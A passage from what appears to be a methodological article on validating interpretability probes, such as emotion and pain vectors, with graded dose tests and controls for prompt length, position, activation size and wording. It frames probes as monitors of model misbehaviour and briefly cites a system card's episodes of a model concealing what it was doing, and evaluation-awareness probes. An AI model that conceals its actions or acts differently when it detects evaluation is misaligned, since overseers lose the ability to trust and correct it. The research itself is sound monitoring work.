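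If the "afraid" readout rises whether the dose is written in digits or words, the rise doesn't depend on particular digit tokens. It could still come from number size, which the wildfire template can test with its distances also written as words. If the rise disappears when the dose is in words, the probe may depend on numerals, or the model may have failed to work out the dose. Asking the model whether the dose is safe would help distinguish these explanations. If it correctly warns against "eight thousand milligrams" while the readout stays flat, the probe failed to detect a danger that the model recognised.

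## Prompt length, token position and activation size

Many things that come in degrees have no number attached, so a researcher has to describe each degree in words. The more serious cases then tend to be longer, because a writer usually makes a case more serious by adding details. A series about an injury might use these messages:

- "I cut my finger." (4 words)
- "I cut my finger and it won't stop bleeding." (9 words)
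- "I cut my finger with a bread knife, it won't stop bleeding and I can see bone." (17 words)

A probe that responded only to the number of words would pass this dose test perfectly. This problem affects numerical series less, though a larger number can also add a token.

Prompt length can affect a probe's readout because activations depend on a token's position in the text, an average over tokens depends on which tokens it includes, and the overall size of activations can change.

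### Position in the text

Many current language models encode the distance between two tokens rather than each token's place in the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found two reasons why a token's place still makes a difference in these models.

One reason is attention, the step in which a layer draws on earlier tokens to update the current one. The weights it gives to the available tokens always add up to 1. If a token attended equally to itself and everything before it, one extra token at the start would lower each weight by 17 percent at position 5 (from 1/5 to 1/6), but by only 2 percent at position 50. The other reason is that many later tokens attend strongly to the first token of the text, which can attend only to itself. This adds information about position to the later tokens' activations.

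Ruscio and colleagues found that the effect of position on attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models was strongest for the first five tokens. It was about a quarter as large over the next seven, roughly half that over the following thirteen, and small after that. Starting every prompt with about thirty identical neutral tokens should therefore remove most of the effect. They measured attention, not probe readouts, so the size of the effect on a fear readout is unknown.

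### Averages over tokens

Some researchers average the readout over all the tokens of a prompt (mean pooling). Suppose every prompt in a series has ten template tokens with a readout of 0, plus a description that gets longer as severity increases. The table shows the average readout for two invented probes.

| Description tokens | All tokens | Each description token reads 0.3 | One description token reads 3, the rest 0 |
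|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Pooling across tokens can create a trend in either direction. The first probe's average more than doubles, although no token's readout rises, because the template makes up less of the prompt. The second probe's average falls because the extra tokens reduce the weight of the one that matters.

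The first token of a text can also distort an average. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) left it out because probes tend to give it abnormally high readings. If the reading were 10 on the first token and 0 on every other token, the average would be 1 in a ten-token prompt and 0.25 in a forty-token one.

Taking the highest reading instead of the average does not remove the effect of prompt length, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high reading. If the readings were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 tokens and 2.2 with 40.

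In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured how much length changes pooled activations. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. With DeBERTa, an older language model, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. The pooled activations of longer comments lie closer to a direction that all comments share, so a probe that overlaps with this direction will respond to length.

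The effect varies widely between models. Both mpnet and BGE were trained to compare sentences, but the similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 in mpnet, with no steady trend, and rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined another embedding model and concluded that length was unlikely to shift cosine similarity much, because no single coordinate correlated strongly with length. Length could still affect a probe, which adds up many coordinates, because weak correlations can accumulate.

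Dividing by the number of tokens can create an effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) scored strings of digits of different lengths in two Qwen models. The correlations were −0.098 and −0.162 when the scores were summed over tokens, and 0.097 and 0.233 when they were averaged. The positive correlations disappeared in comparisons between strings of equal length.

### The size of the activation

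*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that each layer adds to the residual stream and nothing rescales it, so activations grow with depth. Across the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined, the average activation norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. It was also 4.8 to 20.1 times greater in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Raw projections from different models or layers are therefore not comparable.

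A dose test keeps the model and layer fixed, but the length of the activation can still change from prompt to prompt. Since the projection is this length times the cosine, the two readouts can move in opposite directions:

| Prompt (invented) | Length of activation | Cosine similarity | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.075 | 4.5 |
| Severe | 80 | 0.070 | 5.6 |

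Someone who reported only projections would conclude that fear rises with severity, even though the activation turns slightly away from the fear vector. If the cosine were −0.05 for all three prompts, the projection would fall from −2.5 to −4.0. The direction of such a trend depends on whether the cosine starts above or below zero, which is not evidence about the concept.

Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since it can fall even when the projection stays the same. For an activation (3, 4, 0) and a probe (1, 0, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, or 0.60. If the third coordinate grows to 12, the projection is still 3, but the activation's length rises to 13 and the cosine drops to 0.23.

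Real models do have coordinates this large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that they have little effect on what the next layer computes, because each layer normalises its input before using it. A probe that reads the residual stream directly skips this normalisation, so a large coordinate can still affect its readout.

A very large coordinate can also distort the probe itself. In *Don't Ask*, the separation between opposite states such as happy and sad collapsed or reversed for this reason. In Gemma 3, one of the model families in that study, a single coordinate holds a large share of the activation variance.

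An invented case with two coordinates shows how that can happen. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and differs by 2 between happy and sad responses. The second has a standard deviation of 100 and does not differ at all. With 24 independent responses of each kind, the estimated difference in the second coordinate will typically be off by

$$100\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{24}}\approx 29$$

The vector is then close to (2, 29) or (2, −29) and points almost entirely along the second coordinate, which carries no information. If new happy and sad texts differ in that coordinate for some other reason, the readout can score the sad texts higher than the happy ones. Dividing each coordinate of the vector by that coordinate's variance turns (2, 29) into (2, 0.0029).

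The Anthropic team's cleaning step could also remove such a coordinate from an emotion vector if the coordinate varies a lot in neutral text. But it would remain in the activation, so it would still lower the cosine.

### How much of a correlation is length

In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) tested whether sentence embeddings encode the number of propositions (separate units of meaning) in a sentence, which is closely tied to its length. A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence as one list of numbers. Human annotators had already divided 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions. The researchers trained linear probes on embeddings from three models and tested them on 539 held-out sentences. They compared the probes with the token count and two symbolic measures, which count propositions by grammatical rules.

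| Predictor | Rank correlation with human count | With length controlled | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |
| Part-of-speech rules | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

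Token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, the probes still have correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while those of both symbolic measures fall below zero. The correlation for token count had to end up near zero, because controlling for length removes the variation in token count.

The last column comes from 2,341 pairs of sentences that have the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The score is how often a predictor gives the higher value to the sentence with more propositions, and guessing would score 50 percent. Token count cannot order any of these pairs. Matching token counts is the more convincing of the two controls because it makes no assumption about how length affects the readout. A dose test can do the same by comparing a milder and a more severe prompt with equal token counts.

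Length still distorted the predictions of the probes that passed, which were 1.5 to 2.3 propositions too low on average in the longest tenth of sentences. So a probe can track a quantity and still level off in long texts, where the most severe cases in a graded series are likely to be.

The middle column uses partial correlation, which asks how closely two things go together after removing what length predicts about each. For a probe's readout *p*, a dose *d* and a length *l*, it is

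$$r_{pd\cdot l}=\frac{r_{pd}-r_{pl}\,r_{dl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pl}^2)(1-r_{dl}^2)}}$$

Li and colleagues applied it to ranks. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 between probe and dose, 0.95 between dose and length, and 0.93 between probe and length. Then

$$r_{pd\cdot l}=\frac{0.90-0.93\times0.95}{\sqrt{(1-0.93^2)(1-0.95^2)}}=\frac{0.0165}{0.115}\approx0.14$$

Controlling for prompt length reduces the correlation between readout and dose from 0.90 to 0.14. This partial correlation is also fragile. It would be 0.33 if the correlation between readout and length were 0.90 instead of 0.93, and −0.14 if it were 0.96. With the handful of prompts in a typical dose test, chance could easily shift the correlation between readout and length by 0.03.

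In the cut-finger series, prompt length rises with every step in severity, so the rank correlation between dose and length is exactly 1 and the formula gives 0/0. No statistical correction can separate dose from length in such a series, so the researcher has to write prompts in which length does not always rise with dose.

### Where the researcher takes the readout

Whether a probe appears to work can depend on the token position at which it is read. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a probe for evaluation prompts on Nemotron 49B had an AUROC of about 0.8 at the last token in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. When the researchers averaged the probe's score over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.3 from the middle layers onward, so the probe separated the prompts but in the wrong direction. The direction of the separation also depended on the benchmark, because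 a threshold set on two other benchmarks gave below-chance accuracy on this one.

The paper suggests that Nemotron's training may have spread the signal over more tokens. But differences in length and topic between the prompt sets also affect an average over all tokens more than they affect the final token alone. Another possible explanation is a mismatch between how the probe was built and how it was used. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction fitted at the last token does not work well when it is used to score every token and only the highest score is kept.

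A probe's highest reading is also a poor guide to where the concept is in the text. Hollowell ran the 171 emotion vectors over 47,274 documents, and 90 of the vectors (52.6 percent) peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Numerals were the largest group, mostly the digit in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name in anonymised chats. Among the top documents that contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time.

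Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often than the emotion vectors in the same comparison (66.0 percent of the time against 51.5 percent), so the problem is partly one of extreme readings in general. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, which suggests that the vectors peak in the right region but not on the right token. This is a reason not to use the maximum in a dose test, and to be careful about taking the reading at the number.

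Reading a probe at the colon that ends a prompt can be reasonable, since a model may well gather information at a token with no meaning of its own, but a fixed final token can lose some of the signal. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first read its probe at a line break that ended every prompt, and then at the last token of the relevant text. Accuracy rose from about 93 to 99.2 percent, and the concept vector became more than eleven times as long. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), a readout of how concrete a noun is had a correlation of about 0.98 with human ratings when the noun came last in the prompt, and about 0.80 when other words followed it. A readout that stays flat at the colon may therefore mean only that the model did not carry the information to that token.

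### Controls for length and position

The simplest control is to give every prompt in the series the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. "The cut is shallow" and "The cut is deep" match if each adjective is one token, though the adjectives also have their own associations. It also helps to reverse the usual pattern by making the severe prompt shorter than the mild one, for example by comparing "I can't breathe" with a sixty-word description of a paper cut. If the readout follows severity, it should be higher for the short message.

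If the prompts can't be worded to the same length, the researcher can add neutral text to the shorter ones, preferably before the description, so that the distance from the description to the readout position stays the same. The mild prompts get the most padding, so an average over tokens should leave it out, or the padding will dilute those cases most. For the same reason, the researcher should also measure the effect of padding alone by adding increasing amounts to one fixed description. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that effects attributed to length may come from averaging and from changes of meaning within the text. If so, unrelated padding could distort the readout more than padding on the same subject.

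A control series that varies only prompt length tests whether length affects the readout. Liu and Shu used a length-only control to re-examine Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another changed much less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, regardless of topic, author or date, and repeated this fifty times. On average, the replacements reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the groups. In a dose test, the equivalent control would replace each description with a harmless one of the same token count, such as an account of a walk. If the "afraid" readout still rises, length alone can produce at least part of the trend.

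To check for effects of token position, the researcher can end every prompt with the same question and read the probe at several of the question's tokens, as well as at the colon. The Tylenol template already allows this because everything after the number is the same at every dose. A trend that appears at only one of these tokens deserves suspicion.

Reporting the projection, the cosine and the length of the activation side by side is enough to catch changes in activation size. Rescaling each coordinate by its variance protects against very large coordinates, but the variances should come from separate prompts. In a pilot with 48 sentences, Li and colleagues fitted a similar correction on the sentences they were testing. It gave plausible results, which they later retracted. Subtracting an average activation is not enough to remove the effect of text length. When Liu and Shu tried it on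 the shortened comments, the similarity in DeBERTa no longer rose steadily, but it still varied with length, from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

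## Wording and related concepts

Even when the prompts are matched for length, a probe that responds only to words that mark intensity passes the dose test. Anyone who knows the words can put "My neighbour is annoyed", "My neighbour is angry" and "My neighbour is furious" in order without thinking about the neighbour. The same is true of "slightly worried", "very worried" and "extremely worried".

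A text that calls someone furious describes more anger than one that calls him annoyed, so a probe that responds just to the wording can still score both texts correctly. But people in serious trouble often don't name what they feel, and a model that is about to misbehave may not either. A monitor has to work on those texts too, and a readout that rises with stronger emotion words is little evidence that it will.

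### Intensity words in a model's behaviour

Language models order intensity words, at least coarsely. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the instruction "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation" with ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model then set the share of time to spend on innovation. Over 30 runs per word, the rank correlation between the word's expected strength and the share the model set was 0.845.

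The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50, and the five strongest words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70. "Moderately" gave 0.45, lower than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read the word as a request for restraint.

The effect of the words also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Tabach told the model that the current share was between 0 and 10 percent, the correlation was above 0.91. When the stated share was 75 percent, each of the ten words gave a median of 80 percent and the correlation fell to about zero.

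This evidence comes from one model's answers rather than its activations. Tabach also chose the order of the words without checking it against people's judgments. Still, the evidence suggests that a high rank correlation over ten intensity words may reflect only a few distinct levels, and that a word like "moderately" can reverse a curve for reasons unrelated to the concept.

A simple control series for intensifiers applies the same words to something harmless, such as soup that is "slightly salty" or "extremely salty". If the "afraid" readout rises as the soup is described as saltier, the probe responds to the intensifier. Words such as "annoyed" and "furious" have no such harmless use, so the researcher has to convey the emotion without them.

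### The embedding-layer baseline

Banning emotion words from a story leaves clues in its other words. The stories used to build the emotion vectors avoid naming their emotion, yet much of the structure that Hollowell found in Gemma is already present in the token embeddings. To measure how much, Hollowell built the 171 vectors by the usual method, but used each token's embedding instead of its activation. An average of embeddings ignores word order and context.

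The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of valence, or pleasantness. At layer 31, which was used for the main analysis, the correlation was 0.72. Some of what looks like an understanding of pleasant and unpleasant situations is therefore already available from word choice.

The correlation with ratings of arousal, meaning how activated or agitated an emotion is, rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31. "Annoyed" and "furious" are both unpleasant and probably differ more in arousal than in unpleasantness, so the difference between them may depend more on what the layers compute. This inference is tentative because the ratings compare different emotions, not degrees of one emotion. Hollowell did not count the arousal result as a successful replication, because it held only in later layers and with the full set of emotions.

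In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ran a similar check on sentences about pain, using four older sets of word embeddings, which give each word the same vector wherever it appears. Vectors built from these embeddings separated unseen pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the activations of 25 language models.

The embeddings did much worse when the difference depended on context. In the language models, first-person pain sentences scored on average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean of a reference set, and third-person ones scored 0.07 below it. The embeddings mostly showed no such drop, and in two of the four sets the third-person sentences scored higher.

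The same baseline takes almost no extra work in a dose test. The researcher averages the token embeddings of each prompt and projects the average onto a vector built from embeddings. If this readout already rises with the dose, vocabulary alone may explain the trend. Averaging is necessary because the final colon has the same embedding in every prompt, so its embedding alone can't vary with the dose.

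### Emotion without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether probes still detect an emotion when the text doesn't name it. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions through events alone. A scene about grief, for example, describes a table laid for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the topic. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without the emotion.

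In six Llama and Gemma models, linear probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999, and reached that level in the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. Probes that told the eight emotions apart scored at least 0.999 on ordinary texts full of emotion words, but 0.933 to 0.989 on the scenes without them. The drop was largest in the smallest models.

Keeman also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes without them, while probes trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. The probes trained on the scenes transferred better in every model. A probe trained on explicit emotion words apparently learns to rely on them, so it is better to train a probe for a dose test on texts that avoid them, as Sofroniew and colleagues'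 stories do.

The emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral ones, so the probe may have achieved its near-perfect scores by detecting vividness. Keeman therefore wrote 24 equally vivid texts with no human stakes, about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional. At the embedding layer, the average was 0.32, and some texts scored above 0.5. The probe misclassified those texts because of their vocabulary alone, and processing in later layers removed the error.

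These results indicate that probes detect more than emotion words, though one person wrote all the scenes and no independent panel rated them. They don't show that a probe measures degree, because a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 even if it gave a tiresome afternoon and a brother's betrayal the same reading.

### Moderate and peak versions

The set of texts that Keeman (2026) describes in *AIPsy-Affect* adds a difference in degree. It contains 480 texts:

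| Texts | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 192 | An emotion at full strength, without emotion words |
| Matched neutral | 192 | The same people, setting and objects, with nothing at stake |
| Moderate | 48 | The same kinds of situation with lower stakes |
| Vivid neutral | 48 | Detailed description with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass |

In one peak text, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the matched neutral version, he checks the fund and finds that it has grown by four percent. The versions are 82 and 81 words long. Moderate texts make the situation less serious, more ambiguous or more distant in time.

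Keeman derives different predictions from two accounts of what a model represents. If a representation detects emotional significance, its readout should increase from moderate to peak texts. If it marks the category of an emotion, its readout should stay about the same. Keeman did not test either prediction. A flat curve in a dose test might therefore come from a vector that reliably identifies fear but doesn't grade its intensity.

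The only result on intensity so far comes from a separate emotion classifier, trained on Reddit comments. On average, it assigned neutral texts a 0.236 probability of being emotional, moderate texts 0.287 and peak texts 0.439. The order is as expected, but the moderate average is only a quarter of the way from the neutral average to the peak average. The comparison is uneven because the moderate texts cover three kinds of situation and the others cover six.

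Situational words may explain part of the increase. A sentiment lexicon, which scores texts by counting positive and negative words, also separated the peak texts from the neutral ones. The difference came from words such as "death", "died" and "withdrawal" rather than names of emotions. The lexicon did not significantly separate the moderate texts from the neutral ones. So the peak texts contain more alarming vocabulary as well as more serious events, and the embedding-layer baseline is still necessary for them.

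The set is also small for a dose test of one emotion. Moderate texts have no matched neutral versions, so a researcher has to compare them with peak texts about the same emotion and kind of situation. For terror, that leaves six moderate texts and twelve peak ones.

The classifier identified the right emotion for only 5.2 percent of the peak texts, below the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among its seven categories, and it chose disgust for most kinds of text. Its scores still rose with intensity. An "afraid" readout could likewise rise with intensity without distinguishing fear from other emotions.

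### One curve, several concepts

A larger Tylenol overdose is more dangerous, injures the liver more, calls for more urgent action and would make most people more agitated and unhappy. A probe's readout will rise with the dose if the probe responds to any of these properties. Similarly, stronger laser pulses are both more painful and more salient.

A simplified model with two axes, pleasantness and arousal, shows how little two curves can establish. Each vector has a coordinate of +1 or −1 on each axis, in that order: "afraid" and "angry" are (−1, 1), "sad" is (−1, −1), "excited" is (1, 1), and "calm" is (1, −1). The table shows how each readout changes as the activation moves, omitting the vectors' common length.

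| Change in the activation | Afraid | Angry | Sad | Excited | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less pleasant | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| More aroused | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

"Afraid" rises and "calm" falls in every row, so this pattern, which Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Tylenol, doesn't distinguish fear from arousal or from unpleasantness in general. Adding "sad" and "excited" distinguishes the three rows. "Angry" changes exactly as "afraid" does in every row, so evidence for fear in particular would require "afraid" to rise more than "angry", which these two axes can't produce.

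Such a difference is possible with real emotion vectors, because the two leading axes accounted for only about 40 percent of the variance among them in Hollowell's replication. But danger, injury and urgency aren't emotions, so testing for them requires separate vectors.

### Injury without pain

Tagliabue and colleagues did more than most to separate a concept from what accompanies it. Half of their 200 main sentences describe pain, which they take to include grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The other half are controls, which describe threats without harm, anger and disgust, bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral facts.

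Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the main analyses take the readout at that colon. The pain vector is a difference of means between pain sentences and controls, cleaned much like Anthropic's emotion vectors. The team built one version from rigid templates and another from freely worded sentences, and mainly used the second.

A vector built this way could still be responding to injury rather than pain. To test this, the team added sentences in which someone is injured but explicitly feels no pain. These scored between about −0.4 and +0.3 in standard units, depending on the model, while pain sentences scored between +0.7 and +0.9. In all 25 models, the painless-injury sentences scored below the pain sentences and above every other kind of control.

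Injury alone therefore raises the reading, but not to a high level. Tagliabue and colleagues call injury a minor confound, which seems too mild. They standardised the scores on equal numbers of pain and control sentences, so the controls must average about −0.7 to −0.9. That puts painless injuries roughly a quarter to two thirds of the way from the controls to pain.

The pain scores come from first-person sentences only, while the scores for painless injuries are averages over first-person and third-person sentences. Averaged over both persons, the pain score would fall from +0.84 to about +0.39. Part of the gap between pain and painless injury may therefore come from the difference in grammatical person.

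The position of the readout may also matter. When the team averaged over all tokens instead of reading at the colon, painless injuries moved closer to the other controls. The team suggests that by the final token the model has only just processed the statement that nothing hurts. The readout may also partly reflect the words the model is likely to produce next. After a painless injury, models tended to complete "I feel:" with "nothing", but they gave "pain" about 50 times the probability it had after ordinary controls.

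These sentences differ in category, not in degree, but a graded series could use the same contrast. For example, a surgeon's cut could grow from 1 to 10 centimetres, in one series on a patient who is awake and in another on a patient under full anaesthetic. The injury and the numbers are the same in both series, but only the awake patient's pain rises. A series describing a steadily worsening headache would increase the pain without any injury.

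### Rival vectors on the same prompts

Reading several vectors on the same prompts can also narrow down the concept. Tagliabue and colleagues used 420 short conversations in which someone mistreats the model, a user describes suffering, or nothing bad happens. They standardised each vector's readouts within each model because raw projections onto different vectors are not directly comparable.

Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear and only +0.23 on pain. Gaslighting (attempts to make the model doubt what it knows) scored highest on pain, at +0.85. Users describing migraines, broken arms or kidney stones scored −1.43 on pain, the lowest of all 21 categories and lower than casual chat. This suggests that at the start of a reply, the pain vector, despite its name, doesn't measure how much pain the conversation is about.

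To test whether the wording of the insults caused the high scores, the team had users direct the same words at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Across three kinds of hostile message, the pain readout fell by 0.39 to 0.51, while the fear and negative emotion readouts fell by only 0.10 to 0.22. Since the words barely changed, much of the original pain readout must have depended on whom they were aimed at.

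The overlap between concept vectors depends on how the researchers built them. The pain vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the fear vector and 0.21 with the negative emotion vector. When the researchers instead measured every concept against the same neutral sentences, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

Subtracting controls that include fear removes what pain and fear have in common, so a low cosine afterwards is not evidence that the model represents the two separately. Suppose one coordinate stands for unpleasantness and another for hurt, and the average activation is (0, 0) for neutral sentences, (1, 0) for fearful ones and (1, 1) for painful ones. Subtracting the neutral average gives a pain vector of (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the fear vector (1, 0). Subtracting the fearful average instead gives a pain vector of (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with the same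 fear vector.

When two overlapping readouts rise together, one can work out how much of the rise in one is left after accounting for the other. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between a fear vector and a vector for negative emotion, and let Δ be the change in each projection across the series. The change along the part of the fear vector at right angles to negative emotion is

$$\Delta_{\text{rest}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fear}}-c\,\Delta_{\text{negative}}}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

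In Tagliabue and colleagues' data, *c* averaged 0.68. If fear rises by 5 and negative emotion by 6 (invented figures), the remainder is (5 − 0.68 × 6)/0.73, or about 1.3, so most of the rise in fear is shared with negative emotion. If negative emotion rises by only 2 for the same rise in fear, the remainder is about 5.0.

The remainder can be small even if the model represents fear. Fear is itself unpleasant, so removing everything it shares with negative emotion also removes part of fear. A large remainder could also come from danger or urgency rather than fear, and the calculation can only rule out other concepts for which the researcher has a vector.

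### What a fixed set of emotion probes leaves out

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises this last point as an objection to the emotion vectors. Researchers chose the 171 emotions in advance, and anything the model represents at right angles to all of the vectors has no effect on the projections onto them. In Gemma 2 27B, 171 vectors can cover at most 171 of the 4,608 dimensions, less than 4 percent.

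Peiris suggests that a model may represent situations rather than emotions, such as how few options are left, whether anyone is watching, or whether an action is reversible. Since people describe such situations in emotional language, vectors built from emotional stories would partly capture them. A rising "desperate" readout could then mean that the model has few options left. If so, monitoring emotions would work only in situations that people usually describe in emotional terms.

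Part of the evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. According to Peiris, Anthropic compared emotion readouts on different tasks with the models' preferences among those tasks. Across the models, the correlation with preference was +0.35 to +0.43 for arousal, but only −0.14 to +0.22 for valence. Anthropic concluded that the probes tracked heightened engagement, not positive feeling. Someone who had seen only "excited" or "enthusiastic" rise on the preferred tasks could easily have concluded that the models were enjoying them.

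The geometric part of the argument is certain, but whether anything important lies outside the emotion vectors has to be tested. Peiris proposes a direct test using the episodes in the system card where the model concealed what it was doing. The system card analyses these episodes with other tools and doesn't report emotion readouts. If the emotion readouts stayed flat while internal features for concealment were strongly active, the emotion vectors would be missing something a monitor needs. Peiris also objects that the emotional account is hard to falsify because one can pick a different emotion to explain each episode. The situational account has the same weakness, since one can pick a different situation each time.

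This criticism also applies to comparisons with rival vectors. The readout of the "afraid" vector could rise more than those of the other 170 emotions on the Tylenol prompts because "afraid" is the closest match to something that isn't an emotion, such as the likelihood of liver damage. A broader collection, like Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 concepts, makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

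A dose test can check whether a probe responds to a particular feature of the situation rather than the concept itself, once someone has named that feature. To test whether the "desperate" readout follows the number of options left, a user could write that {X} guesses remain in a word game played for fun and lower X from 10 to 1. If the readout rises as the guesses run out, it responds to shrinking options even when almost nothing is at stake. Repeating the countdown with guesses left to open a safe that holds someone's medicine would show how much the stakes add.

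## Combining controls in one design

A word-game countdown tests one rival explanation for a rising readout, but a probe that passes it may still be following number size or prompt length. A design that varies several of these factors independently can estimate how much each contributes to the readout.

### The contrast of contrasts

The simplest version needs two series with the same numbers and token counts. In the target series, danger rises with the number, and in the control series it doesn't. Writing *p* for the readout, the quantity of interest is

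$$K=\left(p^{\text{target}}_{\text{high}}-p^{\text{target}}_{\text{low}}\right)-\left(p^{\text{control}}_{\text{high}}-p^{\text{control}}_{\text{low}}\right)$$

Subtracting within a series removes whatever its template adds at every dose, and subtracting the control series' rise from the target series' rise then removes whatever the number adds in both. If the "afraid" readout rises by 0.055 in the target series and by 0.015 in the control series, *K* is 0.040.

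Scherbakov and colleagues' step-count control had this form, but the number mattered more to one question than to the other. The control series should use a number that matters equally to both questions. Using two drugs with different safe limits achieves this, since the user of either drug needs to know whether the dose is too high.

### Four series with the same numbers

This example uses 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000 in every series. Each number has four digits and should take two tokens in Llama 3.

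- **Low-limit drug:** "The leaflet says at most two thousand milligrams a day. I just took {X} mg."
- **High-limit drug:** the same message with "four thousand" in place of "two thousand".
- **Harmless count:** "I just bought a jigsaw puzzle with {X} pieces."
- **More is better:** "I need four thousand ml of water to last until rescue comes. I have {X} ml."

The drugs have made-up names, so the model has no earlier associations with them. Writing the limits in words means no prompt repeats a numeral. Neutral words pad every prompt to the same token count.

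Each kind of probe should then produce its own pattern:

| Series | Danger reading | Number-size reading | Length reading | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-limit drug | Flat to 2000, then rises | Rises at every doubling | Flat | Small trend, up or down |
| High-limit drug | Flat to 4000, then rises | Same rise | Flat | Probably similar to the low-limit drug |
| Jigsaw pieces | Flat | Same rise | Flat | Small trend, up or down |
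| Water | Falls to 4000, then flat | Same rise | Flat | Small trend, up or down |
| One dose, more neutral text | Flat | Flat | Rises or falls | Small trend, up or down |

The number-size column assumes a roughly logarithmic response, so that each doubling adds the same amount and the curve has no bend.

A real probe may combine several of these patterns. The next table shows invented readouts, each with a danger score in brackets. The score is the number of doublings that separate the amount from the safe one, and is 0 when the amount is safe.

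| Series | 1000 | 2000 | 4000 | 8000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-limit drug | 0.010 (0) | 0.015 (0) | 0.040 (1) | 0.065 (2) | +0.055 |
| High-limit drug | 0.012 (0) | 0.017 (0) | 0.022 (0) | 0.047 (1) | +0.035 |
| Jigsaw pieces | −0.020 (0) | −0.015 (0) | −0.010 (0) | −0.005 (0) | +0.015 |
| Water | 0.040 (2) | 0.025 (1) | 0.010 (0) | 0.015 (0) | −0.025 |

This probe passes an ordinary dose test on both drugs, but it would also pass one on jigsaw puzzles. Subtracting the change in readout for jigsaw puzzles leaves 0.040 for the low-limit drug, 0.020 for the high-limit drug and −0.040 for water. All three results are consistent with an effect of 0.020 for each doubling of danger.

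The most informative comparison is between the two drugs at each dose increase. From 1000 to 2000 mg, both doses stay within the limits and both readouts rise by 0.005. From 4000 to 8000 mg, the danger score goes up by one for both drugs and both readouts rise by 0.025. The readouts rise by different amounts only from 2000 to 4000 mg, where one user exceeds the limit and the other doesn't. A response to number size can't produce this difference, because the numbers and the question are the same for both drugs.

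A probe that registers any broken limit could also produce this result. A fifth series can check for this: "The competition accepts at most two thousand words. My story has {X}." Because this prompt states the limit, the series partly tests whether the model can compare numbers. A pair that requires the model to know the limit itself is therefore a useful addition. One such pair is Tylenol and glucose, since 8000 mg of glucose is about two teaspoons.

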